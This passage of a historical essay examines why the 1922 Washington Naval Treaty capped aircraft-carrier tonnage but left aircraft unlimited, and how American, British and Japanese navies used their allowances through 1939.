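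Among civil aircraft, large airliners were the most plausible bombers. In February 1922 *Aviation Week* described the new Fokker F4, which carried ten passengers and their hand baggage with a single 400-horsepower engine. That load would have weighed nearly as much as one of the 2,000-pound bombs that sank *Ostfriesland*. Fitting bomb racks and a sight and training the crew would have taken much less time than designing and building a new bomber. With few changes, civil flying boats could also have patrolled for enemy ships.

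The premise is much weaker for aircraft that flew from carriers. No airline needed a machine like a carrier torpedo aircraft, which had to carry a weapon of about half a ton under its body, release it while flying low, and withstand heavy landings on a short deck. Preferably, it also had folding wings so that it would fit below deck.

Military aviation was also progressing faster than civil aviation. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1922) reported in November that military and naval aeroplanes had improved substantially in design and performance, while American commercial aviation had made "very little headway". It was therefore becoming harder to match the most advanced naval aircraft by converting civil ones.

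The argument that civil aircraft could be converted to military use does not rule out a narrower limit. The delegates could have limited torpedo aircraft, or the aircraft aboard warships, without restricting airlines. But there are reasons to doubt that this would have worked well. Some of the aircraft that landed on decks were ordinary land fighters with a few changes, so a country could have kept extra ones ashore under another name. The limit on carriers already restricted how many aircraft a fleet could take to sea, although not their quality. And a limit on shipboard aircraft would have left land-based bombers unrestricted, even though these had done the most damage in the tests of 1921.

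#### Planning for 1936

The best defence of the argument is that the delegates were making rules for future civil fleets as well as those of 1921. Salmond explained that no country could give notice to leave the treaty before 31 December 1934, and that the treaty would then continue for another two years. British aeroplanes had carried an average of fewer than 200 passengers per working day since May 1919. The delegates could not know how much larger the airlines would be by 1936, or which country would have the most aircraft.

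Later aircraft partly supported the delegates' reasoning. By the mid-1930s, the German Junkers Ju 52 was both an airliner and a bomber. The Italian SM.79, which became a successful torpedo bomber, began as a design for a fast passenger aircraft. Civil and military designs could therefore still be similar, even for aircraft that attacked ships, as long as they flew from land.

But the delegates limited carriers, which were just as new, despite uncertainty about the future. They could have set a temporary limit on some kinds of military aircraft and reviewed it at the conference they planned to hold eight years later. The length of the treaty was a better reason to avoid a permanent limit than to avoid an eight-year one.

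The second premise, that governments should not hold back civil aviation, is a judgement about priorities. Few people in 1921 would have wanted to hold back a new form of transport for the sake of a more complete naval treaty, although the Allies were restricting civil aircraft in Germany at the time. Even if the delegates were right to leave civil aviation free, they could have asked governments to exchange lists of their larger civil aircraft. That would not have prevented conversions to military use, but each country would have known roughly how many to expect.

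### Were there other reasons?

The delegates had little financial reason to press for a limit on aircraft. Aviation (1922) reported in April that a House committee had included $7,866,500 for naval aviation in its bill for 1922-23. The president had approved an estimate of $17 million, but even this was less than the average of $22 million that the United States had already spent on each of its fifteen unfinished capital ships. This helps to explain why aircraft seemed less urgent, but not why the experts thought a limit impossible. Salmond considered the treaty's main purpose financial but still wanted it to cover aircraft.

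The lack of an acceptable ratio was a more serious obstacle. If the delegates had based shares of aircraft on existing strength, as they had with capital ships, France would have been allowed, by Mitchell's figures, more than three times as many as Britain and over five times as many as the United States. The treaty gave France a third as much capital ship tonnage as it gave Britain or the United States. Those two countries would hardly have accepted such a large French lead in aircraft, and France had no obvious reason to give it up.

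Japan would probably have objected as well. On 14 January the director of its naval air bureau said Japan would insist on at least the same air strength as Britain or America, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Washington Conference* (1922). Yet the plan he described would only have put Japan in fifth place, apparently with 150 aeroplanes, six balloons and four airships. He cannot have influenced the delegates' decision, because he spoke after they had discussed the experts' report. But his demand for equality suggests that Japan would not have accepted three-fifths of the American or British figure for aircraft, although it had accepted that ratio for battleships.

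Royse argued more generally that no country in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. For example, an earlier conference could ban dropping projectiles from balloons because the free balloons of the time were practically useless for bombing. In 1856 the United States refused to give up privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, because it had a small navy and might need the privateers. Royse thought the Washington Conference also succeeded only where its rules fitted military interests.

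The treaty's capital ship terms look like a counterexample to Royse's theory, because the three largest navies agreed to give up 68 ships, built or unfinished, by Salmond's count. Royse could answer that they gave them up together and kept roughly the same relative positions, so none was at a disadvantage. But then his theory adds little to the point about ratios. The countries could limit battleships because they could agree on shares, and they had no such agreement for aircraft.

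French policy may also have made a limit on aircraft harder to agree on. On 21 November the prime minister, Aristide Briand, told the conference that France could not reduce its army while it feared Germany. Most French military aircraft worked with the army, so limiting them would have reopened the argument about its size. Briand's refusal may have discouraged the delegates from going further than the Americans had, but it cannot explain the American proposal, because the Americans had published paragraph 27 nine days before he spoke.

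The way countries organised their air services also made aircraft hard to limit. A limit on aircraft belonging to navies would not have covered Britain's naval aircraft, which belonged to the Royal Air Force. A limit on all military aircraft would have included those of armies, which the naval treaty otherwise did not limit. The delegates could have avoided the first problem by limiting aircraft aboard warships, whichever service owned them. Land-based aircraft were harder to deal with, since a bomber at an army airfield could attack troops one day and a fleet the next.

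Naval officers also had an interest in leaving aircraft unlimited. In August the Joint Army and Navy Board had asked for as much aviation as possible, and the committee's members included men such as Moffett whose job was to build up air services. After the treaty, some American politicians wanted a limit. Hansard's *Armaments Limitation* records that in March 1923 a member of the British Parliament asked about an American resolution for a new conference on all naval and military aircraft. The minister replied that the British government had received no communication about it. The US Navy Department opposed a further conference on aircraft, submarines and smaller warships. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had been a delegate in Washington, thought the first conference had achieved about as much as anyone could hope for.

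The officers' interest is a reason to examine their argument carefully, but it does not make it false. The Americans gave the same reason on the opening day, seven weeks before the experts did, so nobody invented it at the end to excuse a failed negotiation. It was a good reason to doubt a limit on large land-based aircraft, but a poor one for ruling out any limit on ship-based aircraft. The problem of ratios would have remained in both cases, even without civil aircraft.

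### Salmond's regret

In his report to the New Zealand government, finished in July 1922, Salmond regretted that the conference had not found it possible to limit the construction or use of aircraft. He called the future development of military flying a menace to "civilization and humanity".

His naval objection was that aircraft made the future value of the fleets uncertain. The delegates had spent nearly three months settling how many battleships each country could keep. If aircraft could one day sink them easily, the agreed ratio would no longer reflect the countries' relative strength at sea. The extra protection the treaty allowed for old ships might not be enough, because the treaty did not limit the bombs and torpedoes they would have to withstand.

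Salmond's criticism complicates his own defence of the treaty. He praised it for ending the race in which new battleships quickly went out of date, but he blamed their obsolescence on scientific invention as well as on rival countries' more powerful ships. The treaty limited the number and size of new battleships but did much less about invention, because engineers could go on improving the aircraft that might sink those ships. Salmond did not explain how the delegates could have limited aircraft, nor did he accuse them of forgetting the matter.

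## How the treaty capped carriers

Salmond told his government that carriers were the "single case" in which the powers had fixed a ratio for auxiliary ships, meaning warships other than battleships and battlecruisers. The powers agreed only after raising the figures the United States had proposed by more than two-thirds, and did most of the bargaining on the afternoon of 30 December 1921.

### The bargaining over tonnage

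By late December the plan for the other auxiliary ships was collapsing. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble 1993) follows the argument through the committee's minutes. On 24 December Hughes cut his submarine offer to 60,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and suggested the other three countries keep what they had. Four days later the French colonial minister, Albert Sarraut, replied that France needed 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary craft. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, then refused to limit anti-submarine ships.

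Hughes turned to carriers the same afternoon. He kept his November figures and added 28,000 tons each for France and Italy. These amounts matched the capital ship ratio the delegates were then using, 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, with 80,000 tons corresponding to 5. He also proposed a limit of 27,000 tons per carrier, which the November plan had not included.

At that size, 80,000 tons came to just under three carriers, 48,000 to fewer than two, and 28,000 to one. On 30 December Admiral Acton complained that Italy would have no carrier at all whenever its single ship was in dock. According to *Arms of France*, a Press Association cable from Washington, he wanted 54,000 tons, enough for two, provided that no other Mediterranean power received more. Admiral de Bon asked for three French ships of 20,000 tons, two for European waters and one for the colonies, where he thought aircraft would be useful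 for police work. Katō wanted three full-sized ships for Japan.

Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, also called the American figures inadequate. He said that Britain had five carriers and needed to replace four of them. He must have been counting unfinished ships, since only *Argus* was complete with a full deck. He added that Britain could not manage with fewer carriers now that the conference had failed to limit submarines, presumably because carrier aircraft helped protect the fleet.

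Hughes then offered new totals, and everyone accepted them.

| Country | Hughes's offer, 28 December | Request, 30 December | Final total | Ships of 27,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,000 tons | No figure | 135,000 tons | 5 |
| British Empire | 80,000 | No figure | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 48,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 28,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 2, with 6,000 tons left |
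| Italy | 28,000 | 54,000 | 60,000 | 2, with 6,000 tons left |

Hughes remarked that the requests reflected the capital ship ratio. Japan's request matched it exactly, at three ships to five. But France and Italy received proportionally more carrier tonnage than battleship tonnage. Each was allowed a third of Britain's battleship tonnage, and a third of Britain's 135,000 tons of carriers would have been only 45,000. Italy got more than it had asked for because it insisted on equality with France, which had asked for more.

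The five totals added up to 471,000 tons, compared with 264,000 two days earlier, and were together more than thirty times the tonnage of *Argus*. The delegates could set generous limits because hardly any carriers existed. Each country could expect to build several within its total.

Some signatories welcomed the chance to build carriers. Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, calls the American total a "godsend" for naval aviation, since Congress had shown no interest in paying for so many carriers. The US Navy could now argue that it had to build up to the limit to keep level with the other signatories. Gamble points out that carriers also offered work to British shipyards about to lose most of their battleship orders. In 1922 the cap served more as a building target than a restraint, though it later prevented an unlimited race in carriers.

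### Why limit carriers at all?

The treaty limited carriers partly out of fear that a country might use the name "carrier" to get around the limits on battleships. On the morning of 28 December, Hughes proposed that no warship other than a capital ship or carrier should exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns of more than 8 inches. Lee agreed that cruisers needed an upper limit, because otherwise countries could build "capital ships in disguise". But he noticed that Hughes's wording let carriers mount guns of any size. A navy could put battleship guns on a large, fast hull, add a flight deck, and have what Lee called "a capital ship with the addition of flying appliances". He asked for an 8-inch limit on carriers' guns too, and Hughes included it in his proposal that afternoon.

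Lee's own navy had operated a similar ship, *Furious*, which entered service in 1917 with a deck for launching aircraft at the front and a single 18-inch gun at the back.

The danger of disguise explains the limit on guns better than it explains the limit on total tonnage. Carriers with guns no larger than 8 inches could not fight battleships, however many a country built. The tonnage limit came from Hughes's opening principle that each navy should have auxiliary ships in proportion to its capital ships. Lee accepted this for carriers, calling them a "fleet weapon", and said their number should be "adequate and proportionate to the size of the fleet".

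That reasoning held only if carriers continued to support battleships. If carrier aircraft became the main weapon, the size of the battle fleet would no longer indicate how many carriers a country needed. In Gamble's account of these meetings, nobody argued for the cap on the grounds that carrier aircraft might one day sink battleships.

Carriers were also the easiest auxiliary ships to agree on. France wanted submarines because it was weak in battleships, and Britain wanted cruisers and destroyers in response. No country in 1921 relied on carriers in this way, and none had a large carrier fleet to protect from limits.

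A carrier was much easier to limit than an aircraft. It cost millions of dollars, which a legislature had to approve, and its hull stood in plain view for much of the three years that the treaty allowed for building a replacement. Each government also had to report a new carrier's standard displacement, length, beam and draught.

A rival could roughly check a carrier's tonnage from its length, width and depth below the waterline. The underwater part of a fast warship fills a little over half of a box with those dimensions, and a ton of sea water takes up 35 cubic feet. A hull 800 feet long and 90 feet wide that sat 24 feet deep would therefore displace about 27,000 tons.

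### Articles VII to X

The treaty limits carriers in four articles:

- Article VII sets the national totals.
- Article VIII applies the 20-year replacement rule to carriers but exempts the "experimental" ones of November 1921, within the total.
- Article IX limits each carrier to 27,000 tons, except that a country may build up to two of no more than 33,000 tons each if it stays within its total.
- Article X limits guns to 8 inches. A carrier with any gun larger than 6 inches may have no more than ten guns altogether, leaving out anti-aircraft guns and those of 5 inches or less. Article IX reduces the ten to eight for ships above 27,000 tons.

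The origin of the 27,000-ton figure is unclear. Tangredi thinks the obvious source was the British carriers, and he puts all but the first of them at between 26,000 and 29,000 tons. But *Hermes* was only about 11,000 tons, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

#### The two larger ships

The exception for ships of 33,000 tons came from the naval experts who drafted the treaty in January. The Americans wanted to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. The U.S. Navy had designed these ships to displace 43,500 tons and could not reduce that below 33,000. Japan supported the request because it hoped to convert two of its own unfinished ships.

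The British agreed in return for two concessions, according to Gamble. First, the exception would apply to every signatory, and to new carriers as well as conversions, so that the Admiralty could use material it had already collected for two of the new Hoods. Second, Britain could fit the battlecruiser *Renown* with up to 3,000 tons of bulges, which are extra compartments along the outside of the hull that absorb torpedo explosions. *Renown*'s sister ship already had bulges, and the delegates extended the permission to all countries' capital ships.

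The 3,000-ton allowance began at least partly as a concession in a bargain over carriers. This weakens the case that it was a response to the sinking of *Ostfriesland*, although the clause does mention protection against air attack and covers armoured decks as well as bulges.

Tangredi writes that the exception did not help Britain, whose navy was already almost at its total. The British delegates evidently disagreed, since they bargained to widen it. All of Britain's existing carriers were experimental, so it could scrap them and build five new ones.

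A country that used the exception had less tonnage left for other carriers. After building two 33,000-ton ships, Britain or the United States would have had 69,000 tons left, and Japan only 15,000. France and Italy each had 60,000 tons, which was too little for two such ships but exactly enough for one of 33,000 tons and one of 27,000.

A week earlier, Lee had warned about battleships disguised as carriers, yet the experts were now allowing battlecruiser hulls to be converted into carriers nearly as large as the biggest battleship the treaty permitted. The gun limits still distinguished carriers from battleships. A shell's weight increases with roughly the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighed about an eighth as much as a battleship's 16-inch shell.

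#### Why the existing carriers were "experimental"

Lee told the committee on 30 December that the carrier was still at an experimental stage, and Hughes then suggested letting governments replace their existing carriers whenever they wished. Without this exemption, Britain could not have replaced *Argus*, completed in 1918, until 1938, and the treaty could expire before then.

Article VIII's "experimental" label covered British as well as American carriers, and it only let owners replace their ships regardless of age. Tangredi says that the label applied to the American *Langley* and the Japanese *Hōshō* and kept them out of the tonnage totals, but the article does not support this. *Hōshō* was outside the total because it was small.

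The exemption did not cover carriers begun after November 1921. Once completed, such a carrier counted against its navy's total for 20 years unless it was lost, even if the design turned out badly. But the navy could replace the aircraft on board as often as it could pay for them.

### What counted as a carrier

The treaty defined a carrier as a warship displacing more than 10,000 tons and meant only for carrying aircraft. Aircraft had to be able to take off from it and land on it, and its guns had to stay within the limits in Articles IX and X.

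This definition complemented that of a capital ship, which included any warship over 10,000 tons that was not a carrier. A large ship with a flight deck and 12-inch guns would not have qualified as a carrier and would have counted against its owner's battleship allowance, so the drafters had fully addressed the disguise that worried Lee.

The treaty did not count a carrier of 10,000 tons or less as either a carrier or a capital ship, so countries could build as many of these small carriers as they liked. Hansard (1928) records that Rennie Smith, a member of Parliament, asked whether the treaty's total for carriers covered those of every size. William Bridgeman, then the minister for the navy, said that it did not, and confirmed that countries could therefore build smaller ones, subject to the conditions in the definition.

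The drafters probably chose 10,000 tons as the threshold above which a ship counted as a carrier because they had just made it the upper limit for cruisers. Using one boundary for both was simple, and in 1922 a carrier below it could operate only a small number of aircraft. But one such carrier, *Hōshō*, already existed and fell outside the treaty's limits. The powers closed this gap in 1930.

Aircraft on other warships did not count either. In Hansard (1930), another member asked whether the navy had to describe any warship that could launch aircraft as a carrier, and the minister read out the treaty's definition in reply. By that definition, a cruiser or battleship with a few aircraft was not a carrier, because carrying them was not its only purpose.

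The treaty did not limit the number, size, range or load of a carrier's aircraft. Governments had to report a new carrier's dimensions but not the size of its hangar or how many aircraft it would hold. Two months after the signing, Commander Bellairs asked in the House of Commons how many aeroplanes a 27,000-ton carrier could carry. The Admiralty's spokesman, Leo Amery, had just explained that the navy had not completed a design, and he said it was "not in the public interest" to answer, according to Hansard (1922).

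The tonnage limit affected the number of aircraft only indirectly, because a bigger ship had room for more. Standard displacement included a ship's equipment, which presumably covered its aircraft, but aircraft added little weight. A loaded torpedo aircraft of the time weighed about two tons, so sixty of them would have made up less than half of one per cent of a 27,000-ton carrier. A navy could double their number, or replace them with much better ones, and barely change the displacement it had to report.

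### The conference after eight years

Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference on technical developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. It also let any signatory call for a conference sooner if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security.

The eight years began on 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications and the treaty took effect, so the conference was not due until August 1931. That was three months before most of the restrictions on laying down new battleships ended, and a sensible time to ask whether battleships were still worth building. It was a long wait for aircraft, since a navy could have replaced all its planes at least twice by then.

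Nothing in the article adjusted the limits automatically. The delegates named no development that would lead to a change, such as an aircraft able to lift a 2,000-pound bomb from a carrier's deck, and they did not appoint experts to watch for one. If the five powers met and disagreed, the old limits would remain in force. The powers could have added a limit on aircraft at the review, but only with the consent of whichever country then led in aviation.

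## More aircraft from the same tonnage, 1922 to 1939

The treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers at a time when its only one, *Langley*, was still in the dockyard. Almost half of the allowance went on the two unfinished battlecruisers, which joined the fleet in 1927 as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The navy counted them at 33,000 tons each, which left 69,000 tons that it took until 1940 to use up. Meanwhile, its officers learned to operate far more aircraft from each ship than the British had thought possible in 1921.

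### How the United States used its allowance

In 1927 the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the navy secretary on ship design, recommended building a 13,800-ton carrier every year for five years, which would have used exactly 69,000 tons. Moffett, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, favoured small carriers because they offered more flight deck for the same tonnage. For ships of the same shape, deck area grows with the square of length and displacement with the cube, so a 13,800-ton carrier has about a third more deck per ton than a 33,000-ton one.

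President Coolidge approved the programme, but Congress authorised only one ship, in February 1929, and never paid for the other four. According to Scot MacDonald in *Naval Aviation News* (1962), work stopped for several months in 1930 while the government waited for the result of a new naval conference in London. The lowest shipyard bid that September was over $2 million more than Congress had provided. The navy left out the catapults, simplified the gun controls, and replaced the ship's torpedo aircraft with bombers, which meant it did not have to buy torpedoes. The carrier, *Ranger*, joined the fleet in June 1934 at 14,500 tons, 700 more than planned.

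By then the General Board no longer favored small carriers. In September 1932 it asked for two ships of about 20,000 tons, which it now considered the smallest effective size. Moffett had also changed his mind, according to Tangredi, and argued in 1931 that a larger ship could be faster and better protected. The Roosevelt administration paid for the two ships, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, with public works money.

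| Ship | Joined the fleet | Tons counted | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

The last ship, *Wasp*, was sized to fit the remaining treaty tonnage. The General Board had asked for a 15,200-ton carrier to replace *Langley*, which was the tonnage that would have remained if *Ranger* had weighed 13,800 tons and the next two ships 20,000 each. The actual weights differed slightly, leaving 14,900 tons. Tangredi attributes the choice of another small carrier to timing, since Congress approved *Wasp* in 1934, before *Ranger* had shown its faults at sea. But the board had decided eighteen months earlier that 20,000 tons was the minimum, so the shortage of tonnage is the better explanation.

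The table leaves out *Langley*, which displaced about 12,000 tons. The navy made room for *Wasp* by turning *Langley* into a seaplane tender in 1936–37. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons each, but the navy left 3,000 tons per ship out of its count by relying on the treaty's allowance for extra protection. If it had counted their full displacement, *Wasp* could have been no larger than 8,900 tons.

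### Reeves and the crowded deck

At first, American carriers followed the British landing method, in which the crew took each aircraft below on a lift before the next one could land. Naval Gazing (2024) puts the interval between landings at about five minutes in the mid-1920s. At that rate, the last pilot in a group of a dozen waited nearly an hour, and the last in a group of forty would have circled for more than three hours and probably run out of fuel. The landing interval therefore limited the size of the air group, even on a ship with room for more aircraft.

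Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, after running the tactics department and its war games at the Naval War College. The games had convinced him that a carrier's striking power depended mainly on how many aircraft it could get into the air together (van Tol, 1997, *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*). *Langley* had taken part in its first fleet exercise that March, but only to scout.

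Reeves stopped sending aircraft below between landings. An arriving aircraft caught its hook on a wire stretched across the rear of the deck. The crew unhooked the aircraft, wheeled it forward and raised a wire barrier behind it, to keep the next aircraft from hitting the parked ones if it missed the wires. Once all the aircraft had landed, the crew pushed them back to the rear, refuelled them and readied them to take off again. In June 1926 the Bureau of Aeronautics reported that the barrier had worked, according to the chronology reproduced by HistoryCentral.

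The speed of aircraft handling depended on the deck crew. Reeves and *Langley*'s second-in-command, John Towers, divided them into specialised teams with coloured shirts. Men in green released the aircraft's hook, men in blue moved the aircraft, and men in purple refuelled it. The system is still in use (Naval Gazing, 2025). Early carriers also had wires running along the deck to keep aircraft from swerving, but trials on *Langley* and *Saratoga* in April 1929 confirmed that the navy could do without them. *Ranger* later had outriggers, beams that let the crew park aircraft partly over the side.

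Accounts disagree about how much *Langley*'s air group grew, and they differ more about its original size than its final size. Naval Gazing gives an increase from about a dozen aircraft to about 40, Tangredi gives 24 to 48, and Defense Media Network's *Aircraft Carrier Evolution* says the group roughly quadrupled. *Langley* launched 35 aircraft before dawn in an exercise off Hawaii in May 1928, so an air group of about 40 is plausible. According to Tangredi, Reeves also increased *Saratoga*'s air group from 74 to 90.

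These changes used hardly any of the American tonnage allowance, since the barrier and wires weighed very little, but they made flying more dangerous. Under the British system, a pilot who missed the wires had an empty deck ahead and could take off and try again. *Langley*'s pilots objected to losing that chance, but they were naval officers under Reeves's command, and he overruled them. Moffett was also willing to accept a high rate of damage to aircraft in peacetime.

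Reeves also found more uses for the aircraft. In December 1926 he reported on a competition in which fighters dived at 45 degrees from 2,500 feet to drop light bombs, according to HistoryCentral. The navy later designed all its fighters to carry bombs, so the fighters that defended the fleet could also join an attack.

### Aircraft per 1,000 tons

The following figures are approximate because some navies counted spare aircraft and others did not, and because a ship's air group changed as aircraft grew larger.

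| Carrier | Standard displacement in tons | Aircraft | Aircraft per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Langley* before Reeves (US) | 12,000 | 12 | 1.0 |
| *Langley*, 1928 | 12,000 | 40 | 3.3 |
| *Saratoga*, about 1930 | 33,000 | 90 | 2.7 |
| *Ranger*, 1934 | 14,500 | 75 | 5.2 |
| *Yorktown*, 1937 | 19,800 | 80 | 4.0 |
| *Eagle*, 1924 (Britain) | 22,600 | 21 | 0.9 |
| *Courageous*, 1928 | 22,500 | 48 | 2.1 |
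| *Ark Royal*, 1938 | 22,000 | 60 | 2.7 |
| *Akagi*, 1927 (Japan) | 26,900 | 60 | 2.2 |
| *Ryūjō*, 1936 | 10,600 | 48 | 4.5 |
| *Sōryū*, 1937 | 15,900 | 63 | 4.0 |

Small carriers hold more aircraft per ton because of the geometry that appealed to Moffett, so the fairest comparison is between carriers of similar size. *Yorktown* and *Ark Royal* were both modern designs of roughly 20,000 tons, and *Yorktown* carried about 50% more aircraft per ton. *Langley* is the clearest evidence for Reeves's methods because it was the same ship before and after he introduced them.

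Around 1930 Britain had six carriers totalling about 115,000 tons, with room for roughly 180 aircraft. The three American carriers totalled about 78,000 tons and could operate around 220. According to Defense Media Network, the British had asked for a large allowance in 1921 partly because they believed that no carrier could operate many aircraft. The resulting limit was generous, and the Americans benefited most from it.

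The British carried only as many aircraft as their hangars could hold, chiefly because the navy deferred to Royal Air Force pilots when it tested how many aircraft a carrier could handle. The pilots did not want to risk landing behind a row of parked aircraft, and a British captain, who usually knew little about flying, could not easily overrule them. In the United States, by contrast, a law of June 1926 reserved command of carriers for officers qualified as naval aviators or observers. Van Tol adds that the RAF consistently opposed larger air groups because every aircraft bought for a carrier left the RAF less money for bombers.

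Britain was also stuck with old ships, because its governments would not pay for the replacements that the treaty allowed. Officers therefore developed their methods on ships that held few aircraft, and van Tol thinks this taught them the wrong lessons. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) points out that the British and American navies hid their advances from each other until the winter of 1940–41, so British officers had little chance to copy American methods before then. During the war the British adopted the American deck park.

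Japanese carriers also kept most of their aircraft in hangars. *Ryūjō* and *Sōryū* carried many aircraft for their tonnage because their designers stacked two hangars on light hulls with little protection. *Ryūjō* was so top-heavy that the navy had to rebuild it. American designers also gave up some protection by using wooden flight decks, which crews expected to repair at sea.

Aircraft per ton only partly measures how well a navy understood air power. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) concludes that all three navies underestimated air power, and that the British were the least perceptive and the Japanese the most, though the differences were small.

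### The raid on the Panama Canal

Fleet Problem IX, held in January 1929, was the first big exercise for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. One fleet attacked the Panama Canal and the other defended it. *Saratoga* left the attacking fleet with a single cruiser and swept wide to the south. Before dawn on 26 January, it launched about 70 aircraft, which reached the canal soon after sunrise and made mock attacks on the locks at the Pacific end. The defenders did not intercept them in time, and the umpires ruled that the aircraft had destroyed their targets.

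Such a large raid depended on Reeves's methods, since the aircraft had to be ready on deck together. The raid also suggested that a carrier could be useful well away from the battleships, which undermined Lee's 1921 argument that the number of carriers should be proportionate to the battle fleet. But the umpires ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* later that day, and neither side used live weapons. The exercise was better evidence that a carrier could get within range unnoticed than that it would survive afterwards.

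In 1932 *Lexington* and *Saratoga* carried out a similar mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Van Tol finds that senior officers now accepted carriers in several roles, but not yet as an independent striking force. He is puzzled that the War College did so little in the 1930s to work out how a larger group of carriers might fight together, since it could have done this in war games without extra ships.

### New rules in 1930 and 1936

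A year after the canal raid, the naval powers met in London. They left the carrier totals of 1922 unchanged, even though an American carrier could now operate many more aircraft for its size, but they extended the limits to carriers of 10,000 tons or less. NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* defines a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft and built so that aircraft can take off from it and land on it.

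*Ryūjō* shows why they did this. Japan laid it down in November 1929 to a design of about 8,000 tons, too small to count toward the limits. Under the treaty signed in April 1930, it did count. Japan then added a second hangar, doubling the planned air group from 24 to 48. Whether or not the new rule prompted this change, a ship that used up scarce tonnage had to carry more aircraft to be worth building. Japan later announced *Sōryū* at 10,050 tons, but it displaced nearly 16,000 when the navy completed it in 1937, after the limits had expired.

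The new definition also left out warships that carried aircraft but had other purposes, such as a cruiser with guns at the front and a flight deck over its rear half. The treaty allowed flight decks on cruisers without counting the ships as carriers, but only on a quarter of each country's cruiser tonnage. It also prohibited adding landing decks to existing battleships, so countries could not turn them into part-time carriers.

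Moffett wanted eight of these "flying-deck cruisers", at 10,000 tons each. He probably chose that number because a quarter of the American cruiser allowance of 323,500 tons was just under 81,000 tons, enough for eight. The navy secretary asked Congress for $20 million to build one as an experiment, and Congress refused.

One clause set a limit in aircraft instead of tons. Supply ships, troopships and other vessels not built for fighting were exempt from the treaty, but they lost the exemption if they could launch aircraft and were designed to operate more than three at sea. The drafters evidently thought they could verify how many aircraft a ship was designed to carry. They could have set a similar limit for carriers, but it would have been harder to enforce, since Reeves had shown how quickly a carrier's air group could grow beyond the number the ship was designed for.

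Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused it equality. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that set no limit on total carrier tonnage. It limited each new carrier to 23,000 tons, down from 27,000, and its guns to 6.1 inches. Without Japan, the powers could not agree on a ratio for total tonnage, but they could still limit the size of individual ships.

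Britain used the full 23,000 tons for *Illustrious*, begun in 1937, but put much of the weight into an armoured hangar. The ship was designed to carry only 36 aircraft, or 1.6 per 1,000 tons. Japan, no longer bound by treaty limits, began two carriers of about 25,000 tons each that each held twice as many aircraft.

### Did the limits on battleships create the carrier fleets?

In 1973 the political scientist Hedley Bull drew a lesson from these treaties for American and Soviet negotiators, who were then discussing limits on nuclear weapons. He argued that limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines, and that an agreement covering only intercontinental weapons could have a similar effect. Ernest May summarises Bull's argument in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

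The converted ships are the best evidence for Bull's argument. Without the treaty, the United States would have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers, and Japan would have finished *Akagi* and *Kaga* as big-gun ships. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, add that the treaty encouraged navies to build carriers by leaving them little room for new battleships but plenty for new carriers. Van Tol is otherwise sceptical about the treaty's effects, but accepts that unrestricted spending on battleships might have crowded out carriers and their aircraft.

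But Congress was slow to fill the carrier allowance, which suggests that the limits did not push American effort strongly into carriers. Counting *Langley*, the United States had used about 58 per cent of its allowance by the end of 1927 and added no more tonnage until 1934. By then Britain and Japan had each used about 85 per cent. Van Tol, drawing on a study by Hone, Mandeles and Friedman, finds no compelling evidence that the Americans would have built more carriers in the 1920s and 1930s without the treaties, given the political opposition to defence spending.

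Congress's treatment of *Ranger* supports this for the 1920s. The navy's plan fitted the treaty exactly, but Congress paid for only one of its five ships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the navy's senior officer, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended more carrier aviation in 1925, along with modernised battleships, long-range submarines and large cruisers. Coolidge cut the budget, and Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but funded only two. Eberle was trying to make up for the loss of forward bases in the Pacific, which the treaty had forbidden the United States to fortify further. He wanted alternatives, as Bull's argument would predict, but the limits on bases seem to have mattered to him as much as those on battleships.

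Money limited American carrier building more than tonnage did until 1933, but tonnage was the tighter limit for a few years after that. Once Roosevelt had funded *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, the navy had too little tonnage left for a third ship of the same size and had to accept the smaller *Wasp*. The tonnage limit affected the size of *Wasp* more than the number of carriers. It lapsed at the end of 1936, yet Congress did not authorise another carrier until May 1938, so Defense Media Network goes too far in calling the treaty system the main constraint on American carrier building by the late 1930s. Somogyi and Blanton, citing an earlier book by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, say that both the American and British navies were slow to add carriers even after Japan had left the system.

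However, Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, treat both tight budgets and the treaties as results of a reaction against arms spending after the First World War. The politicians who refused to pay for carriers had supported the treaty for much the same reason. They might have cut battleships even without it, in which case the treaty deserves less credit than Bull gave it for shifting effort to carriers.

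Congress was more willing to pay for aircraft, which no treaty limited. The 1926 law that put aviators in charge of carriers also began a five-year programme to give the navy 1,000 aircraft, three years before Congress authorised *Ranger*. In 1938 Congress added 40,000 tons to the total for carriers and, in the same act, allowed the president to increase the number of naval aircraft to "not less than" 3,000.

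## Attempts to limit aircraft directly, 1919 to 1934

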